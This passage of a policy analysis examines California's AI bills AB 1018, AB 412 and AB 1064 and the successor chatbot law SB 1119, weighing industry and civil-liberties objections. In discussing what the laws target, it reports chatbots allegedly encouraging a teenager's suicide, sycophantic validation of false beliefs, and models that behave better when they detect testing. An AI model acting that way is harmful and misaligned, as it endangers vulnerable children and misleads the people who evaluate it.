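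Bauer-Kahan did not agree to drop the notices and appeals altogether, which CCIA called the industry's second priority, or to stop cities and counties from making their own rules. The bill could hardly have worked without the notices, because an applicant rejected by software would have had no reason to suspect that software was involved, and so no reason to appeal.

CCIA also cited Colorado, which had replaced its 2024 law with SB 26-189, as a warning. CCIA described the new law as a substantial retreat and an "untested regulatory experiment". The comparison supports waiting to see how the replacement works, but it doesn't show that AB 1018 repeated Colorado's original mistake, because Bauer-Kahan had just scaled back her own bill substantially. CCIA also used Colorado as a model, because the state already had the kind of enforcement terms that Bauer-Kahan granted on 28 August.

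The concessions did little to reduce the opposition. Between the floor analyses of 24 and 30 August, three opponents, including the California Bankers Association, were dropped from the list and four were added: the state's Department of Insurance, an association of private colleges, and the counties of Ventura and Contra Costa. Bauer-Kahan's district office is in San Ramon, in Contra Costa County. Both counties would still have had to comply, unlike the state agencies that the same amendments had exempted. The Senate never held a final vote, and there is no reason in the legislative record.

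A narrower bill did become law that autumn. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, explain that SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must have a human corroborate the result, then tell the worker about it. Newsom's decision to sign the bill suggests he could accept the cost of some notices. But SB 947 covers far fewer decisions than AB 1018, and only where employers rely mainly on the software, which is closer to the limit the industry had wanted.

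### Startups and small employers

The American Innovators Network opposed AB 1018 as well as AB 1064. It makes the "Little Tech" argument that regulation meant for big companies hurts startups more. There is good reason to think so when a cost is roughly the same for every firm. A hypothetical $50,000 audit would take 5% of the revenue of a startup earning $1 million a year and 0.005% of the revenue of a company earning $1 billion. The audits and yearly assessments in the 2025 text were this kind of cost, and the bill had no general exemption for small developers.

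Small deployers got some relief, though not consistently. An early version exempted those that had fewer than 55 employees and affected fewer than 6,000 people over three years. SHRM called this exemption ineffective because one job advertisement can attract thousands of applications. That criticism is fair for employers that recruit online, since three advertisements with 2,000 applicants each would have reached the limit. The exemption would have worked better for a small landlord. By August 2025 CalChamber was complaining that the bill applied even to businesses with no employees.

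A headcount exemption is also flawed, because ten people can build software that screens a million applicants. The limit on the number of people affected therefore made sense, and part of it survived in the final text. Under that text, a deployer that substantially modified a system took on a developer's duties if it used the system for decisions about more than 6,000 people in three years or supplied it to others.

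Removing the assessments and audits mattered far more to startups that sell these systems than the exemption for deployers with 25 or fewer employees, which did not help them as developers. The Little Tech argument was strong against the 2025 bill but much weaker against the final text. However, OCBC still thought that uncertainty and the risk of civil liability would discourage smaller firms from adopting AI.

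### AB 412 and small AI developers

AB 412, the copyright bill, would have imposed a different cost. A developer would need good records of its training data, or some way to search it, to tell a copyright owner whether a work had been used to train a model. A large company can assign staff to this, but a small one may be adapting someone else's model without ever having seen the training data.

Mullin (2025), in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, wrote for EFF that the bill "threatened small developers" in the name of transparency, and called its delay that July a victory for innovation and the open web. If small developers had dropped out, the large AI companies would have faced less competition, which was not the aim of a bill meant to help artists. The risk depends on how much searching the bill would have required, since answering individual requests is less of a burden than publishing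 a full list of works.

EFF is also a more persuasive critic than the investors behind Little Tech, because it doesn't oppose compliance costs in general. Alajaji (2026), in *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, celebrated SB 947 as one of the session's wins, even though the bill gives employers new duties.

Bauer-Kahan responded by accepting amendments that narrowed the bill, but EFF still opposed it in 2026. Senate Appropriations, the committee that finally stopped the bill, reviews costs to the state rather than to startups.

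## Chatbot limits for children and free speech

Opponents of AB 1064 argued that it would in effect have barred children from using chatbots, and that this would have violated children's right to receive information. Governor Newsom accepted the first claim when he vetoed the bill. SB 1119, the law that followed in 2026, covers much the same chatbots but requires specific safeguards rather than a near-guarantee of safety.

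### What AB 1064 would have required

The final text is in AGORA's *CA AB 1064 September 2025 (Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. It defined a companion chatbot as a generative AI system that "simulates a sustained humanlike relationship" by doing all of three things:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the chat and keep it going
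- asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt
- keeping up a dialogue about matters personal to the user

The bill excluded systems used solely for customer service or inside a business, and those designed and marketed solely for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

A company could offer a companion chatbot to someone under 18 only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of any of the following:

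- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drug or alcohol use, or disordered eating
- offering mental health therapy without a professional's direct supervision, or discouraging the child from getting help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- having erotic or sexually explicit interactions with the child
- putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires ahead of factual accuracy or the child's safety
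- putting engagement ahead of the safeguards against the other five

Until 2027, these limits would have applied only if the company actually knew the user was a child. After that, it would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise. The attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation without showing that anyone was harmed. A child who suffered actual harm could have sued for punitive damages as well as compensation.

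Earlier versions of the bill covered much more. In April 2025 it applied to any AI system that children were highly likely to use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1064*. By May it covered companion chatbots and systems that collected children's biometric data, gave children social scores, assessed their emotions or scraped pictures of their faces. In July Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop a rule requiring consent before developers trained these systems on children's personal information, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. The amendments of 5 September removed the remaining limits on training, the protections for whistleblowers and everything that wasn't about chatbots, according to the Senate floor analysis.

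### Which chatbots the bill covered

CCIA told Newsom that the definition might cover "effectively all chatbots". Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress similarly wrote, in an op-ed that Lima-Strong quotes, that "you'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit".

Bauer-Kahan's side agreed that the bill covered general-purpose chatbots. The legislature's analysis of the vetoed bill, the California Assembly's *Governor's Veto* (2025), says the definition deliberately included those that simulate relationships, such as the version of ChatGPT that allegedly coached Adam Raine. Leaving ChatGPT out would have made little sense, since the bill's findings cited his death. The analysis also says the definition drew on a recent New York law to keep the states' rules uniform. This is a weaker defence because New York only required chatbot companies to have a suicide protocol and tell users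 they were talking to an AI. A broad definition mattered much more in the California bill, where it would have decided whether a company could serve children at all.

"Effectively all" was still an exaggeration. Most chatbots remember things and will discuss personal matters, but many don't ask unprompted emotional questions. CCIA answered that the bill didn't define "emotion-based", so a chatbot that asked whether the user needed anything might qualify, since a desire is arguably an emotion. That argument is strained, but CCIA also gave a better example, a chatbot that prompts a child to keep a journal about their mental state. The bill might well have covered that by accident.

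The letter also attacked wording that was no longer in the bill. It objected to restrictions on products "intended to be used" by or on a child, a phrase from the draft that CCIA had criticised in June. It warned that a tech support chatbot might be covered, although the final text excluded systems designed and marketed solely for technical assistance. It argued that companies would be in trouble because some children would foreseeably lie about their age, but the final rule depended only on what a company knew or had reasonably determined. When the letter quoted the final rule, it left out the exception beginning with "unless", which made the rule look like a flat ban.

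### Could any chatbot have passed?

The critics had a stronger argument against the capability test. A chatbot generates its replies from statistical patterns, so a developer can make a harmful reply very rare but can't show that it will never happen. The test in AB 1064 was based on what a chatbot was capable of, regardless of how rarely it went wrong or how hard the company had tried to prevent it.

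The bill's findings made failures easy to foresee, because they stated that safeguards weaken in long conversations and when users hint at distress instead of expressing it directly. A court might have read "foreseeably" as excusing freak failures, but a lawyer suing a chatbot company could have quoted those findings in response.

The Assembly's analysis defended the bill as a narrow ban on a "closed list" of the worst behaviour. A closed list limits the subjects a company has to guard against, but it doesn't make any of them easier to rule out completely. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that companion chatbots for children should be "safe by design". Few people would disagree with that aim, but the bill didn't describe any amount of testing or design work that would have been enough.

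The opponents' examples, which the Assembly's analysis quotes, vary in quality. In one that is silly but valid, a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT whether Santa is real. A chatbot that says yes is putting the child's belief ahead of factual accuracy, which the fifth item on the list prohibited. The analysis calls that item "excessive sycophancy", but the prohibition wasn't limited to excessive cases. The bill didn't require the chatbot to say Santa isn't real, since it could tell the child to ask a parent. But a company would have had to be confident that its chatbot would never say yes. An attorney general is unlikely to sue over Santa, but a company's lawyers have to go by the text.

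In another, a child with an eating disorder asks for weight-loss tips without mentioning the disorder. The opponents thought ordinary advice about healthy eating could count as encouragement. That reads the bill too broadly, since advice to eat more vegetables doesn't encourage disordered eating, even in a child who has an eating disorder. But the bill didn't define "disordered eating", and a request for help skipping meals would have been a harder case.

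They also asked whether a chatbot should "coldly" tell a child that a sick parent will die. A chatbot can answer kindly without lying, and it would rarely have the parent's prognosis anyway.

### Would companies have shut children out?

Some companies might have banned minors if AB 1064 had become law. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, announced a ban on under-18s in late October 2025 after several lawsuits, even though Newsom had already vetoed the bill. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes how Meta and OpenAI responded to similar pressure with parental controls, while Google tightened its content rules for teenagers. Under AB 1064, a ban would have been the safest choice for any company that wanted to keep all three features in the bill's definition.

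A company could also have offered children a chatbot without one of those features. For instance, a chatbot with no memory between conversations would arguably have fallen outside the definition, so the capability test wouldn't have applied. Bauer-Kahan would probably have welcomed this, because the bill's findings describe heavy personalisation as harmful in itself. Opponents who argued that the bill amounted to a total ban did not address this option.

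The American Innovators Network's advertisements warned that AB 1064 would block "the tools students and teachers need", and the coalition led by CCIA predicted that students would lose customised tutors and translation tools. But a translation tool does not need to ask how a child is feeling. A tutor that remembers a pupil's weak points is closer to the bill's definition, but the bill covered it only if it also asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a personal dialogue.

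The claim is more plausible for general-purpose chatbots that pupils use for homework. The definition of an operator also included local government agencies, so a school district that supplied such a chatbot could probably have been liable itself.

### The right to receive speech

The constitutional argument rests mainly on two Supreme Court cases. In *Erznoznik v. Jacksonville* (1975), the court struck down a restriction on drive-in films that was meant to protect children from nudity. It held that government may keep protected material from minors "only in relatively narrow and well-defined circumstances". In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. In June 2025, CCIA compared AB 1064 to the video game law and called the concerns behind the bill "evidence-free". That label was unfair even then, because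 the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, had sued over his death in October 2024, and the allegations in their lawsuit were some evidence, though not findings.

EFF's *Concerns with Legislature's Approach to Young People's Online Safety* (2025), a letter to legislative leaders that May, also raised constitutional objections, listing AB 1064 and SB 243 among bills "laden with unconstitutional provisions". The letter didn't identify the provisions, and it addressed a much broader draft of AB 1064. Committee staff did not list EFF among the supporters or opponents of AB 1064 in July 2025 or SB 1119 a year later. Nor did they list the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) or the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), two other groups that often litigate over speech. EFF's 2026 request for a veto of AB 1709 concerned social media. The free speech case against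 the chatbot bills therefore came mostly from trade groups.

Bauer-Kahan's committee answered the free speech objection most fully in its 2026 analysis of SB 1119. Its staff argued that the First Amendment protects people, and that a chatbot composing text word by word isn't passing on a message from any person. They cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 concurring opinion, that protection may weaken as an AI system acts more autonomously. They also pointed to the Setzer case, in which a federal judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence and let the suit go ahead on a product liability theory. The case has since settled, so it offers other courts little precedent.

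This is a decent answer to a company that claims a right to speak through its chatbot. It is less convincing about the child's right to listen, the subject of *Erznoznik* and *Brown*. The law professor Cass Sunstein, whom staff quote at length, warns that limits on AI speech might violate the rights of human beings. Staff said only that it is "not clear" whether courts will extend children's right to information to text from a machine. They added that the bill mostly targets things an adult would get into legal trouble for saying to a child. That is true of sexual grooming or encouraging suicide, but an adult can lawfully flatter a child or agree with something false.

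### Age checks

A company that has to treat children differently must find out which users are children, which usually means checking adults too. EFF described three common methods in its 2025 letter: profiles from data brokers, facial recognition and government identity documents. Each requires sensitive information, and users have to trust that the company won't keep or sell it. EFF argued that these checks also deter people who need anonymity, such as teenagers seeking help with abuse at home.

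AB 1064 didn't prescribe a method for checking users' ages, and it copied its age rule from SB 976, California's 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. The Daily Journal's *Tech groups ask Newsom to veto child chatbot restriction bills* (2025) reports that the legal argument against such rules weakened during 2025. In June the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on adult websites, and in September a federal appeals court left SB 976's age rules in place for the time being. EFF's privacy objection doesn't depend on those rulings, and AB 1064 didn't adequately address it.

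### The veto

In his message, Newsom called the interactions that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent", but warned that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on chatbots for minors. He wanted teenagers to learn how to use AI safely, which he thought they couldn't do without access to it. He had just signed SB 243, and he promised to build on it with another bill in 2026.

According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight*, Bauer-Kahan replied that her bill "would have still allowed for educational tools for children" and that she was open to talks about what Newsom wanted. She was right about tools that didn't act like companions. Newsom was right that the makers of ChatGPT and similar products would have had good reason to exclude children from their standard versions, but he didn't consider in his message whether they might have offered children a different version.

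### What SB 1119 changed

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the sponsor of AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure on children's chatbots. They halted it after child safety groups and others criticised its contents and the attempt to bypass the legislature. SB 1119 and its Assembly counterpart, AB 2023, adopted much of the measure's framework. The main duties in SB 1119 begin on 1 July 2027, according to the final text reproduced by GovBuddy.

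| | AB 1064 | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | "Not foreseeably capable" of six harms | "Reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour |
| Flattery | Can't put validation ahead of accuracy or safety | No "excessive praise or flattery" out of proportion to the context |
| Memory | Part of the definition | Off by default for children |
| Time limits | None | By default, one hour per session and two hours a day |
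| Parental controls | None | Parents can change the defaults, or block access for under-16s |
| Outside audits | None | Every two years, starting by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Civil penalties | $25,000 per violation | For each affected child, up to $5,000 per negligent violation or $15,000 per intentional one |
| Suits by families | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; emotional harm must be serious |

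SB 1119 takes its definition from SB 243. The definition covers AI systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and is no narrower than the one in AB 1064. TechNet complained that it included general-purpose AI. SB 1119 keeps the broad definition but changes its consequences, so a company can now offer children a chatbot that occasionally goes wrong, provided the company took reasonable measures and met its other duties.

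The new wording also addresses the opponents' examples. A chatbot can tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real, because putting accuracy first is no longer a criterion in the law. The ban on encouraging disordered eating now refers to widely adopted clinical standards.

### Reactions from both sides

In its April 2026 letter on SB 1119, the coalition led by CalChamber welcomed the decision to let young people use AI with different levels of protection. It still opposed the bill unless amended, and took the same position on AB 2023 in the California Chamber of Commerce's *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA AB 2023* (2026). It objected to yearly risk assessments, outside audits and punitive damages, and argued that a ban on attempting to "diagnose or treat" a child might cover ordinary wellness tips.

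The bill was amended over the summer to address many of these points. The 25 June version required companies to assess risks and pay for an audit every year. The final law requires them to assess risks before releasing or substantially changing a chatbot, and to have an audit every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. The amendments also added the word "reasonable" to the duty to take preventive measures, removed punitive damages, and repealed SB 243's separate rules for minors in response to TechNet's complaint about overlapping laws. The final law still bans attempting to diagnose or treat a child. It also keeps the standard of "severe" psychological harm to a "reasonable child", which CalChamber considered very hard to apply.

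The Children's Advocacy Institute, based at the University of San Diego School of Law, thought the bills were too weak. Its letter, *SB 1119 and AB 2023* (2026), made three complaints:

- The bills stopped a chatbot from claiming to be human but let it behave like a loving friend.
- They addressed psychological harm only if it was severe.
- They didn't require companies to check whether a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested.

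The first complaint is the best. A lonely child may not care whether a friend is human, and the institute imagined a chatbot that follows every rule while telling the child, "I will be thinking of you while I am gone". By July the institute had moved to supporting SB 1119 if it was amended. The final law bars chatbots from simulating romantic interest, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. It doesn't ban simulated friendship itself, and it mostly doesn't address the other two complaints.

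OpenAI told Newsom in *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) that it "strongly supports" the bill. Its support is striking because Adam Raine's parents are suing the company, but OpenAI had already announced linked parent accounts, memory controls and alerts to parents, so it had less to change than some rivals. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had tried to lobby Newsom before the vote. It is unclear whether this affected the bill's text.

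Free-speech objections remain. The American Innovators Network argued that an earlier ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies was too vague and would invite censorship. The newer wording, "excessive praise or flattery," is plainer, but companies still have to guess how much praise is too much. The institute's demands conflict with these objections, since a stricter ban on friendliness would regulate even more of what a chatbot may lawfully say.

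The time limits may be harder to defend in court. In 2025 EFF argued, citing *Brown*, that parents may restrict their children's access to lawful speech but the government can't impose the restriction as a default. SB 1119 does roughly that by limiting a 17-year-old who uses a chatbot for schoolwork to two hours a day unless a parent links an account and raises the limit. On a literal reading, nobody could raise it for an emancipated 17-year-old, because the law doesn't count that teenager's parents as parents. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, recommends leaving time limits to families.

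SB 1119 does better than AB 1064 on privacy. Companies rely first on an age bracket that a parent sets on the child's device, so users don't have to send an identity document to every chatbot. This resembles the "child flag" that Ambrose recommends, although EFF has warned that device settings work badly in households that share one device. If the age bracket isn't available, companies fall back on the age rules of SB 976. A company can avoid determining ages only by giving every user the children's protections, and an adult would then keep the two-hour limit until the company actually knew that they were an adult.
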